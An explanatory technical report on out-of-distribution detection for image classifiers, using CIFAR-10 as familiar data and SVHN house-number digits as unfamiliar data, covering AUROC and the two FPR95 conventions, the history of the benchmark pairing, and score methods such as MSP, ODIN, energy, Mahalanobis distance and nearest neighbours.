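# Testing out-of-distribution detection with CIFAR-10 and SVHN: what the results do and do not show

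## What is an out-of-distribution detection test, and how is it scored?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising when a machine-learning model in use receives an input that does not come from the same source as its training data. The term appeared in 2017. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), explains the need for it with everyday examples. An app that sorts photographs of food should reject a selfie instead of classifying it as a dish. A self-driving car should warn the driver and hand over the controls when it encounters an object unlike anything in its training data.

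Much of the research uses image classifiers and measures progress on standard pairs of datasets. Researchers train the classifier on one dataset, and it should then flag images from the other as foreign. One familiar pair is CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, and SVHN, which contains images of house-number digits. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a set of university lecture notes, still lists this pair among the commonly used combinations. This report calls the test that uses it "the SVHN test".

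### Why a classifier needs a separate alarm

A CIFAR-10 classifier is a neural network that computes ten raw scores, called logits, for any image, one per class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all ten. The probabilities add up to 100%, and the class with the highest one is the answer. The network has no output for "none of these", so it will label a photo of a house number as an airplane, a frog, a ship or one of the other seven classes. Training does not help, because every training picture belongs to one of the ten classes. Yang and colleagues call this the closed-world assumption, meaning that the pictures the classifier is used on are assumed to come from the same distribution as the training pictures.

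Softmax often gives one class a high probability even when the image is unlike anything in the training data, because exponentials grow fast. If nine logits are 0 and the tenth is 2, the tenth class gets 45%. If the tenth logit is 4, it gets 86%. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attribute some very confident but meaningless predictions to this growth. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91%. A CIFAR-10 classifier's top probability averaged 72% on photographs of scenes from another dataset and 77% on noise, where an even spread over ten classes would give 10%. Somebody who sees only "frog, 72%" cannot tell whether the picture contains a frog, or any animal at all. If such images were flagged, the system could pass them to a person or fall back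 on something more cautious.

One option is to add an eleventh class called "other", but it is hard to decide what to put in it. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, object that the possible outside images are endless. Valdenegro-Toro warns that a network trained to spot particular kinds of outside images will do well on those and fail on others. That warning may be too pessimistic, because Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained with a large and varied collection of outside images and got better detection on kinds the network had not seen. Many methods instead leave the ten classes as they are and compute a separate number, the OOD score, which is higher when the input looks less familiar.

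### The two datasets

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels, with 6,000 in each of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). The training set has 50,000 images and the test set has 10,000, with 1,000 test images per class. The images come from the larger collection 80 Million Tiny Images. The classes do not overlap, but their boundaries are a little arbitrary. "Automobile" includes sedans and SUVs, "truck" includes only big trucks, and neither includes pickup trucks.

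Netzer, Wang and colleagues introduced SVHN (Street View House Numbers) in *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*. They built it from Google Street View pictures of urban areas in various countries. An automatic detector proposed patches that might contain a house number, and paid workers removed the mistakes and transcribed the digits. The researchers made the detector unselective so that it would not bias the collection, and 99% of the patches the workers looked at were false alarms. The version used in detection tests has single digits, 0 to 9, cropped and resized to 32×32 pixels in colour, the same format as CIFAR-10. It has 73,257 training digits, 26,032 test digits and 531,131 "extra" digits that are somewhat easier to read. Fonts, colours and lighting vary widely, and many digits are blurred. Netzer and colleagues estimate that people read 98% of the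 test digits correctly.

### Running the test

The first step is to train a network without any SVHN images. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark that compares some forty detection methods under common conditions, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) train a ResNet-18 (a fairly small image network) for 100 passes over the CIFAR-10 training images. The trained network classifies about 95% of the held-out CIFAR-10 images correctly. Classifying such images is the network's ordinary purpose, so a detector that ruined this accuracy would be useless.

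Next, the experimenter computes an OOD score for unseen CIFAR-10 images and for SVHN images. One simple score is the negative of the network's highest class probability, so images the network is less sure about count as more unfamiliar. Zhang and colleagues keep back 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 test images for tuning and score the other 9,000. The SVHN digit labels do not matter, because the detector only has to flag the images as unfamiliar, not identify the digits.

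The last step compares the two lists of scores. In use, a detector needs a threshold: it flags every image that scores at or above the threshold and accepts the rest. A lower threshold catches more house numbers and also flags more perfectly good photographs of horses. If every SVHN image outscores every CIFAR-10 image, some threshold separates them without error. Usually the two lists overlap, and the published figures are ways of measuring the overlap. (Some papers define the score the other way up, so that high means familiar. Flipping the sign converts one into the other.)

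The test assumes that the unseen CIFAR-10 images come from the same source as the training images. Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023), in *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models*, checked this with a standard measure of distance between two sets of images, computed from the features of a separate network. The distance was 5.20 between two batches of CIFAR-10 training images and 5.21 between a training batch and a test batch, so the assumption holds up well for CIFAR-10. For SVHN, the same distances were 3.3 and 16.7, so its official training and test sets do not match, and the test set seems to contain easier images on the whole. This mismatch does not harm the SVHN test as long as everyone takes the digits from the same set, but a score measured on SVHN's training digits may differ from one measured on its test digits.

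### What counts as unfamiliar

Images from the same source as the training data are in-distribution (ID), and images from a different source are out-of-distribution (OOD). Definitions vary in how different the source has to be. Liang and colleagues require only that the two distributions differ. Zhang and colleagues found no formal definition in earlier work and proposed a stricter one, which treats each image and its correct label as a pair. Nearly all of the OOD distribution's probability must fall on pairs where the ID distribution has almost none. Under this definition, a picture of a car is OOD for a dataset of labelled animals, because a car with the label "car" never occurs in that dataset. Images of house numbers are OOD for CIFAR-10 under either definition.

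A picture can differ from the training data in two ways. Under a semantic shift, it shows something the classifier was never taught. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a system that is shown a bicycle when "bicycle" is not one of its classes. Under a covariate shift, the look of the picture changes but the correct label stays the same, as when a system is shown familiar kinds of object at night. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) defines a semantic shift as one where the test and training labels do not overlap, and a covariate shift as one where the distribution of images changes but the probability of each label given the image does not.

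Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag images of known classes that look unlike the training images, as well as images from new classes (semantic shift). Yang and colleagues mainly target semantic shift, because the classifier has no correct answer to give. Zhang and colleagues agree, and say a good system should still label a blurry photograph of a dog as a dog. Valdenegro-Toro would also flag a dog that looks very unlike those in the training set, such as one of a missing breed. The disagreement matters for the SVHN test because house numbers differ from CIFAR-10 in both ways. Digits are new classes, and a tight crop of a printed numeral looks unlike a photograph of a deer. A good score therefore does not show which difference the detector responded to.

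Researchers also sort OOD data by how similar it is to the training data. Near-OOD images resemble the training images in content and appearance. For example, CIFAR-100, a companion dataset from the same tiny-images collection, has a "pickup truck" class that closely resembles the cars and trucks in CIFAR-10. Far-OOD images differ in both content and appearance. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues put SVHN in this group, along with handwritten digits, textures and scenes, and they expect the far group to be easier to detect. They grouped the CIFAR-10 datasets by what the images show. They found that hard to do for ImageNet, a much larger dataset with a thousand classes, so they grouped those datasets by how well detectors performed on them. Whether "far" refers to image content or to earlier detection results therefore depends on the benchmark.

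### AUROC

The main figure reported is usually AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen OOD image gets a higher OOD score than a randomly chosen ID image. To compute one by hand, suppose five CIFAR-10 images score 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.90, and five SVHN images score 0.50, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.95. In this invented example, four of the CIFAR-10 images get low scores, but one, perhaps of a frog half hidden in leaves, gets a high score.

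Five images on each side make 25 pairs. The SVHN image at 0.95 outscores all five photographs. Each of the other four SVHN images outscores four photographs and loses to the odd frog. That is 5 + 16 = 21 wins out of 25, so the AUROC is 84%. (A tie would count as half a win.)

The name is short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", and the curve comes from sliding the threshold down through the scores:

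| Threshold | SVHN images caught | CIFAR-10 images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.90 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.50 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.10 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The same 84% is the area under the curve that plots the share caught against the share wrongly flagged. The curve has height 0.2 over the first fifth of the horizontal axis and height 1 over the rest, so the area is 0.04 + 0.80 = 0.84.

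A useless detector scores 50% and a perfect one 100%. A detector that scores 90% puts one pair in ten in the wrong order. Hendrycks and Gimpel suggest calling scores above 90% "excellent" and scores of 80% to 90% "good", but they describe this scale as debatable and imprecise.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a classifier can be badly overconfident about everything and still have a high AUROC. For example, the CIFAR-10 classifier whose top probability averaged 72% on out-of-distribution scenes separated those scenes from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 95%, because its top probabilities on CIFAR-10 images tended to be even higher.

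### FPR95 and its two meanings

AUROC summarizes performance across every threshold, including many that nobody would choose, whereas FPR95 measures it at a single strict one. FPR95 is the false positive rate when the true positive rate is 95%. The threshold is set so that the detector correctly identifies 95% of the positive images, and the score is the percentage of negative images it then misclassifies. Papers differ in which images they count as positive.

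Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich treat OOD images as positive, as in a medical test, where "positive" means that the test found something. Their FPR95 is the share of ID images the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the OOD images. In the example, catching 95% of five SVHN images means catching all five, since four would be only 80%. That requires lowering the threshold to 0.50, where the detector wrongly flags one photograph in five, so FPR95 is 20%.

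Liang and colleagues treat ID images as positive. Their metric, FPR95, is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts as ID when it accepts 95% of the ID images. With only five photographs, reaching 95% means accepting all of them, including the odd frog, which requires a threshold above 0.90. The detector then also accepts four of the five house numbers, so FPR95 is 80%.

The same detector, with the same ten scores, therefore has an FPR95 of 20% or 80%, depending on the version. The gap is this wide because a single odd photograph sets the second threshold. One photograph matters less in a real test set of 10,000, where the detector can flag the 500 oddest and still accept 95%. But the first version always depends on the scores of the most familiar-looking house numbers, and the second on those of the strangest-looking photographs. If the outlier were a house number with a very low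 score instead of the odd frog, the first version would give the higher FPR95.

In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) count ID images as positive, so they treat a wrongly flagged ID image as a false negative and report the rate of these errors as FNR@95. Hendrycks and colleagues, they note, call the same quantity FPR@95. AUROC does not depend on which class is counted as positive. Hendrycks and Gimpel show that swapping the positive class and flipping the sign of the scores leaves every pairwise comparison unchanged, so the example gives 84% either way.

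Similar FPR95 figures can measure different errors, which is easy to miss. For a simple detector based on the highest class probability, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, Liang and colleagues report an FPR95 of 34.7% on one outside dataset, and Hendrycks and colleagues report 34.9% averaged over several. The second figure does not replicate the first, because the first is the share of outside images accepted as familiar and the second is the share of familiar images flagged as outside.

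Papers still differ on which errors they call false positives. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) counts OOD examples mistaken for ID, while *What Information Matters?* (2026), which deals with graph data, counts ID samples mistaken for OOD. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) avoids the term and reports TPR5, the share of OOD samples detected when 5% of ID samples are wrongly flagged as OOD. Subtracting TPR5 from 100% gives Liang and colleagues' FPR95.

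Both versions have advantages. An engineer can set Liang and colleagues' threshold before any foreign image has turned up, because it needs only familiar images. The other version needs a sample of foreign images to set the threshold, and in real use nobody knows in advance what those will be. But it measures how many false alarms come with catching nearly all foreign images, which matters most to someone who can't risk missing many. Neither version accounts for how rare foreign images are in use, which can greatly change what a good score means in practice.

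From here on, FPR95 treats OOD images as positive unless noted otherwise. It is the share of ID images flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of the OOD images. This matches the OOD score, where higher values indicate OOD images. Figures quoted from a paper keep that paper's convention.

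## Why did SVHN become the standard unfamiliar dataset for CIFAR-10, and what does that choice assume?

The SVHN test grew out of the practice of training a classifier on one public dataset and taking the unfamiliar images from another, which Hendrycks and Gimpel began in a paper posted in October 2016 and published the following year. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". According to the survey, earlier work on spotting anomalies with deep classifiers often used low-quality or proprietary datasets, and reusing existing datasets made evaluation easier.

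Hendrycks and Gimpel tested their CIFAR-10 classifier on random noise and on SUN, a collection of photographs of 397 kinds of scene, rather than on SVHN. They also gave product reviews to a classifier of film reviews and Chinese speech to a recogniser trained on English. They wrote that tying future evaluations to their exact datasets was "needless" and that a variety of tasks would be better.

### Who first paired the two datasets

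The earliest experiment to pair SVHN with CIFAR-10 appears to be in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016). It reversed today's test by training networks on SVHN's house numbers and then testing them on CIFAR-10 photographs. The method was an ensemble, which averages the probabilities from several networks that start from different random settings. The paper measures the entropy of those probabilities, which is low when one class gets nearly all the probability and highest when all ten classes get equal shares. On the photographs, the ensemble gave less confident predictions than a rival method that switches off random parts of a single network. The paper shows this with histograms and gives no AUROC.

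For most of 2017, researchers tested CIFAR-10 classifiers on datasets other than SVHN. In June, Liang and colleagues followed Hendrycks and Gimpel's set-up, using TinyImageNet (photographs from 200 ImageNet classes), two collections of scenes called LSUN and iSUN, and two kinds of noise. In September, Mandelbaum and Weinshall (2017) came close to the modern pairing in *Distance-based Confidence Score for Neural Network Classifiers*. They paired SVHN with STL-10, a ten-class photograph dataset much like CIFAR-10, and used each in turn as the unfamiliar dataset, though they called their test datasets "contrived". With ordinary training, a score based on the highest class probability had an AUROC of 81% when the house numbers were unfamiliar and 91% when the photographs were. The direction evidently matters, so a result for one direction cannot be assumed to hold for the other.

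*Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, November 2017) is the earliest clear case of the standard setup, with CIFAR-10 for training and SVHN as the foreign data. For their main comparison, Lee and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 classifiers. One was trained in the usual way. The other also saw SVHN training images and learned to spread its probabilities evenly over the ten classes for them, so SVHN was not unfamiliar to it. They tested both on SVHN test images and on three kinds of image that neither had seen. The table gives the share of foreign images that the detector flagged when it accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images.

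| Foreign images | Ordinary training | Training that included SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 13.7% | 99.8% |
| TinyImageNet | 13.6% | 9.9% |
| LSUN | 14.0% | 10.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 2.8% | 3.3% |

Training a CIFAR-10 classifier with SVHN images as unfamiliar examples let it detect almost all SVHN images but barely improved its detection of other unfamiliar datasets. In the reverse experiment, a digit classifier trained with CIFAR-10 photographs as unfamiliar examples flagged at least 99.9% of the images from every unfamiliar dataset, including the three it had not seen. Lee and colleagues suspected that SVHN does not cover the other unfamiliar datasets. They argued that unfamiliar training images work best when they are close to the familiar ones, and SVHN images are not close to CIFAR-10 photographs.

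In early 2018, SVHN was not yet the standard unfamiliar dataset for CIFAR-10. In *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, DeVries and Taylor (2018) trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and SVHN but never tested the classifiers for one on images from the other. Their out-of-distribution images came from Liang and colleagues. *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (2018) reports results for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, CIFAR-100, LSUN and TinyImageNet, and describes the last three as visually much more similar to CIFAR-10.

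Two papers later that year gave the pair its lasting prominence. In July, Lee, Lee and colleagues followed their November 2017 paper with *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), which introduced a detector that measures how far an image's features lie from those of the nearest class. The paper used CIFAR-10 and SVHN to show what each component of the method contributed. The highest-probability score reached an AUROC of 89.9%, and the complete method reached 99.1%. In October, *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) reported a surprising result for generative models, which learn how probable each image is. Models trained on CIFAR-10 rated SVHN's house numbers as more probable than CIFAR-10 photographs, which the paper calls the "CIFAR-10 vs SVHN phenomenon".

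### Why it was convenient

The early papers give little justification for choosing SVHN. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues come closest to giving a reason, noting that the two datasets have images of the same size but different content. Both datasets are also free to download, and researchers already used them to train classifiers, so the data and the code to load it were usually available.

SVHN images are already 32×32, the same size as CIFAR-10 images, so every laboratory can use the same pixels without resizing or cropping. Photographs from TinyImageNet and LSUN are too big for a CIFAR-10 network, so researchers have to shrink them or cut out a 32×32 patch. Liang and colleagues did both and treated the results as separate datasets. For one network, their detector misclassified 4.3% of the TinyImageNet patches as familiar images, but 7.5% of the shrunken versions. They also found that the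 patches were more than four times as far from CIFAR-100 in statistical distance as the shrunken images were, probably because a patch shows only a fragment of a scene.

SVHN is also convenient because it shares no classes with CIFAR-10, so nobody has to search it for overlapping images. Such images would make the test hard to interpret, because the classifier might be correct to accept them.

These are good reasons for using SVHN as one test among several, because they make the experiment easy to run and the labels for familiar and unfamiliar images easy to trust. They don't show whether house numbers resemble what a deployed classifier would encounter.

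### An old pair with unsettled labels

Researchers still test with CIFAR-10 and SVHN in 2026, but they do not agree on what the pair tests. Zhang and colleagues label SVHN far-OOD. One 2026 paper calls the change from CIFAR-10 to SVHN a domain shift, and another describes the whole far-OOD group as covariate shift.

Some of this is loose vocabulary. In their ensembles paper, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues already used "domain shift" as another name for out-of-distribution examples. More often the term refers to the same task in a new setting, such as recognising dogs in drawings after training on photographs. "Covariate shift" fits worse, because a picture of a 7 has no correct label among CIFAR-10's ten classes. "Domain shift" does at least draw attention to how different the images look.

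### Five assumptions

Anyone who treats success on SVHN as evidence that a detector works in general relies on the following assumptions, stated or not.

1. The detector responds to what an image shows, and not to incidental features of its appearance. The 2018 results of Lee and colleagues give some reason for doubt. They computed their score at several depths of a CIFAR-10 network. Early layers, which mostly respond to simple patterns such as edges and colours, often separated TinyImageNet and LSUN from CIFAR-10 better than the final features did. For those datasets at least, good detection does not seem to require much information about the objects in the picture.

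2. One distant dataset can stand for the unfamiliar inputs that a classifier meets in use. Scores vary a good deal between foreign datasets: with the same network, the detector of Liang and colleagues had an AUROC of 99.1% on TinyImageNet patches and 89.8% on CIFAR-100. DeVries and Taylor pooled five sets of real images and required a single threshold for all of them, which they considered closest to the position of a real detector. That is a harder and fairer test than any one dataset, though the pool still contains only images that researchers thought to include.

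3. Nobody fitted the detector to SVHN beforehand. In the 2017 experiment SVHN was part of the training data, but the fitting can be much less visible than that. For their 2018 detector, Lee and colleagues chose the settings with the help of 1,000 images from each foreign dataset, and it flagged 96.4% of house numbers while accepting 95% of CIFAR-10 images. When they chose the settings without any SVHN images, using deliberately altered CIFAR-10 images instead, the figure fell to 75.8%. Liang and colleagues' detector fell from 86.6% to 40.3% in the same comparison. The drop was not universal, since on a different network the 2018 detector lost only about one percentage point.

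4. A classifier's score can say whether an input comes from another distribution. This is less obvious than it sounds, because a classifier learns to tell ten classes apart and never learns which images are common. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that its highest probability tends to be lower both for foreign images and for familiar images that it gets wrong. DeVries and Taylor turned this to advantage by setting their threshold with misclassified CIFAR-10 images in place of foreign ones, and the average of their detector's two error rates rose by less than two percentage points. That is useful to an engineer who has no foreign images. It also raises the possibility that the score measures how difficult an image is to classify, with foreign images merely tending to be difficult.

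5. Success with unfamiliar images says something about other abnormal inputs. Two kinds matter here: adversarial examples, which an attacker changes slightly so that the model misclassifies them, and backdoor inputs, which carry a trigger pattern that the model learned from poisoned training data to answer with the attacker's chosen class. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues call adversarial examples "a particularly hard case of out-of-distribution examples", while Hendrycks and Gimpel dealt with them in a separate paper. The 2018 detector of Lee and colleagues offers some support for a connection. With settings chosen on adversarial examples alone, it still reached an AUROC of 95.5% on SVHN, against 89.9% for the highest-probability score. But the assumption needs the inference to run the other way, from house numbers to attacks. For backdoors the difficulty is greater still, because the model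 has met the trigger in training and the input is, in that respect, familiar.

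## How do detectors turn a classifier's output into a score?

How well those assumptions hold depends partly on which number the detector computes. A late layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier produces a list of numbers called features (512 of them in a ResNet-18), and the final layer combines these in weighted sums to get the ten logits. Some detectors compute the OOD score from the logits and others from the features. Most are post-hoc detectors, which use an already trained classifier without changing it. Deep ensembles and outlier exposure also change how the classifier is trained.

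The scores below have very different units, but this doesn't matter because AUROC depends only on how a score orders the images. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) prove in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* that two scores give the same AUROC on every pair of ID and OOD data if and only if a strictly increasing function turns one into the other. So taking the logarithm of a score, or adding 100 to it, gives the same detector.

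### Maximum softmax probability

Write zᵢ for the logit of class i and pᵢ for its softmax probability. The softmax function and the simple score based on the highest probability are then:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

OOD score = −maxᵢ pᵢ

Researchers call this score maximum softmax probability, or MSP. It relies on the classifier spreading probability over several classes when an image is unfamiliar, instead of concentrating it on one. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried a score that measures how far all the probabilities are from an even spread, and its results closely tracked MSP's. MSP is still a strong baseline, which Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, call highly competitive even on newer and harder benchmarks.

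MSP depends only on the gaps between the logits, not on how high or low they are overall. Adding 4 to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same amount, so the probabilities don't change.

### Temperature scaling and ODIN

The detector of Liang and colleagues, called ODIN, keeps the idea of MSP and adds two adjustments. One is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a number T before applying softmax:

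pᵢ(T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At T = 1 this is ordinary softmax. A higher T flattens the probabilities. Liang and colleagues tried values up to T = 1000, where the top probability for ten classes is barely above 10%. That number is useless as a measure of confidence, but detection only requires ranking inputs by their scores.

The order changes because ordinary softmax exponentiates the logits, which leaves the low ones with little effect on the top probability. In an invented example with only three classes, a photograph of a dog gets logits of 7 for dog, 4.3 for cat and 0 for truck, and a foreign image gets 3.4, 0 and 0. At T = 1 the top probabilities are 93.6% for the dog and 93.7% for the foreign image, so MSP wrongly scores the foreign image slightly higher. At T = 10 they are 44.2% and 41.3%, so the dog scores higher.

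Liang and colleagues use a series expansion to show that at high temperatures the score depends almost entirely on the average gap between the top logit and the others. In the example, that gap is 4.85 for the dog and 3.4 for the foreign image. They suggest that real images behave this way because a CIFAR-10 dog looks much like a cat and nothing like a truck, so its logits are widely spread. A foreign image they examined had one large logit and nine others bunched together. In their experiments, raising T much beyond 100 brought no further gain.

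ODIN's other adjustment changes the image itself. The detector works out how the log of the top probability would respond to a small change in each pixel value (the gradient), and then moves every pixel value a tiny step ε in whichever direction raises it:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log maxᵢ pᵢ(T))

ODIN then runs the altered image x′ through the network and uses the resulting top probability as the score. The alteration raises the log of the top probability by about ε times the sum of its absolute slopes with respect to the pixel values. Liang and colleagues found that this sum tends to be larger for CIFAR-10 images than for most out-of-distribution images, even when their original scores are equal. If the sums for two such images were 100 and 40, and ε were 0.0012, a value used in one of their experiments, the log scores would rise by 0.12 and 0.048, a difference of 0.072.

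ODIN's step reverses a well-known method for making adversarial examples. An attacker changes the pixels slightly to lower the correct class's score, while ODIN changes them to raise the score of the class that already ranks highest, so it needs no label. Too large a step makes detection worse because the approximation behind it no longer holds. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) modifies the search for the best step size ε so that it needs no out-of-distribution images.

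### Maximum logit and energy

Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the MSP score, with or without temperature scaling. Suppose a three-class classifier gives one input the logits (4, 1, 0) and another the logits (8, 5, 4), which are each 4 higher. The exponentials for the first input are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so its MSP score is 54.6 / 58.3 ≈ 0.936. The second input also scores 0.936, and the two scores are equal at any temperature. The logarithm of the sum of exponentials ("log-sum-exp") does differ, at log 58.3 ≈ 4.07 for the first input and 8.07 for the second.

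| | Logits (4, 1, 0) | Logits (8, 5, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability (MSP) | 0.936 | 0.936 |
| Highest logit | 4 | 8 |
| Log-sum-exp | 4.07 | 8.07 |

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use the negative of log-sum-exp as an OOD score and call it the energy, a name from physics:

E(x) = −T · log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Detectors normally set T to 1, which makes the energy the negative log of the softmax denominator, as *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes. Higher energy means a less familiar input. In the example, the energies are −4.07 and −8.07, so the first input counts as less familiar.

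Taking logs in the softmax formula shows how the energy and MSP are related:

log MSP = maxᵢ zᵢ + E(x)

For the first input this is 4 − 4.07 = −0.07, and for the second 8 − 8.07 = −0.07. On familiar images the highest logit tends to be higher and the energy lower. Both carry information about familiarity, but much of it cancels when MSP adds them. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a network's top probability was 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 for an SVHN house number, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

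That pair is a best case for the mechanism. In the same paper's results for all of SVHN, with 95% of CIFAR-10 images accepted, switching from MSP to energy cut the share of house numbers accepted as familiar from 48.5% to 35.6%, but it also lowered AUROC from 91.9% to 91.0%.

Liu and colleagues argue from the training loss that logits should be lower for unfamiliar images. The loss is −log of the probability of the correct class, and reducing it raises the correct logit and lowers the others. Since the largest logit dominates the energy, the energy of the training images falls overall. This is only a plausible tendency. The loss depends only on the probabilities, so adding a constant to all ten logits would leave it unchanged, and it does not determine how high the logits of a house number should be.

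The maximum logit is a simpler score that also keeps the level:

OOD score = −maxᵢ zᵢ

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed the maximum logit as a score for classifiers with hundreds of classes, many of them nearly alike. Suppose a photograph of a dog gets a logit of 9 for each of two similar breeds and 0 for everything else. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is then at most 50%, so the detector may flag an ordinary dog merely because its breed is hard to name. The maximum logit is 9 whether or not a second breed scores as high. The change matters much less on CIFAR-10, which has few classes, with little overlap. In the paper's comparison, average AUROC there was 90.08% with MSP and 90.22% with the maximum logit.

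Energy and the maximum logit usually agree closely, because with ten classes log-sum-exp exceeds the highest logit by at most 2.3. They differ when several classes have high logits. Logits of (4, 4, 4) have a log-sum-exp of 5.10, so that input counts as more familiar by energy than (4, 1, 0), even though the classifier is completely undecided about it. MSP ranks the two inputs the other way round, and the maximum logit scores them equally. Using energy or the maximum logit therefore assumes that an unfamiliar image will produce low logits for every class, which is slightly different from the assumption behind MSP.

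### Mahalanobis distance

Feature-based detectors use an image's features instead of the class scores, on the assumption that the features of unfamiliar images will be far from those of the training classes. To measure this distance, the 2018 detector of Lee and colleagues treats each class as a cloud of points around its average.

The detector first averages the features of the training images in each class, which gives ten class means μᵢ. Next it measures the shape of the clouds. For each training image n, let dₙ be its features minus the mean of its own class. The shared covariance matrix is

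S = (1/N) Σₙ dₙdₙᵀ

where N is the number of training images. The matrix records how much each feature varies within a class and how pairs of features vary together. The OOD score of a new image with features h is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

OOD score = minᵢ (h − μᵢ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μᵢ)

Multiplying by the inverse of S rescales the space so that a step counts for less in directions where the classes vary a lot and more in directions where they hardly vary.

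Two features are enough to show the effect. Suppose there are equal numbers of cats and trucks, with the cat mean at (0, 0) and the truck mean at (0, 10). Within each class, the first feature has a standard deviation of 3, the second has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the two vary independently. Here are the distances of two new images from the cat mean, which is the nearer mean for both.

| New image | Ordinary distance | Mahalanobis distance |
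|---|---|---|
| A, at (4, 0) | 4 | 4 / 3 ≈ 1.3 |
| B, at (0, 2) | 2 | 2 / 0.5 = 4 |

A is farther than B from the center of the cats by ordinary distance, but B is much farther by Mahalanobis distance, because many cats lie 4 units out along the first feature and almost none lie 2 units out along the second.

The covariance has to be computed within the classes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, points out that the shared covariance is the weighted average of the classes' own covariances, which differs from the covariance of the whole dataset. In the example, the cats and trucks sit 10 units apart, so pooling them around a single overall mean would raise the second feature's standard deviation from 0.5 to about 5. B would then be only 0.4 from the cats, and A would again look stranger than B.

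Each class could have its own covariance matrix, but a shared matrix can be estimated from all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images instead of only the 5,000 in each class. With 512 features, a covariance matrix contains 131,328 distinct numbers to estimate. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) explains that if a class had fewer images than there are features, its own matrix would have no inverse. The paper also notes that the distance is sufficient by itself when the matrix is shared, whereas comparing probabilities properly with separate matrices would require an extra term for the size of each cloud.

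Lee and colleagues give a theoretical argument for modelling each class's features as a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. If the features of each class are Gaussian and all classes share a covariance, then the correct class probabilities take exactly the form of a softmax classifier. They want to infer the reverse, that a softmax classifier has Gaussian features, but this does not follow, so they say only that the features "might" be Gaussian. They also found that assigning images to the class with the nearest mean by Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as softmax. But Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a standard statistical test on the features and rejected the Gaussian shape for each class. With thousands of points, such a test will detect even small departures, so the result does not show how much the error matters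 in practice.

The full detector also nudges the image towards the nearest class mean before scoring, much as ODIN nudges it towards the top class. It then takes a weighted sum of distances from several layers, with weights that Lee and colleagues fitted using examples of abnormal images. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the plain distance in the final features reached an AUROC of 93.9%. Adding only the nudge raised this to 98.3%, adding only the combination of layers raised it to 98.4%, and adding both raised it to 99.1%. Some later papers, including one by Tajwar and colleagues, use only the final features to avoid needing abnormal images for the weights, so "Mahalanobis" in a table of results can refer to quite different detectors.

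### Distance to the nearest neighbours

The detector of Sun and colleagues drops the clouds and compares a new image with the training images directly. It stores the features of all 50,000 training images, after dividing each feature vector by its length so that every vector has length 1. A new image gets the same treatment, and its score is the distance to its k-th nearest training image:

u = h / ‖h‖

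OOD score = ‖u − u₍ₖ₎‖

Here u₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest of the stored vectors. For CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues use k = 50, chosen from ten values between 1 and 5,000. With k = 50, a foreign image looks familiar only if at least 50 training images have vectors close to its own, so a single odd training image is not enough, as it would be with k = 1.

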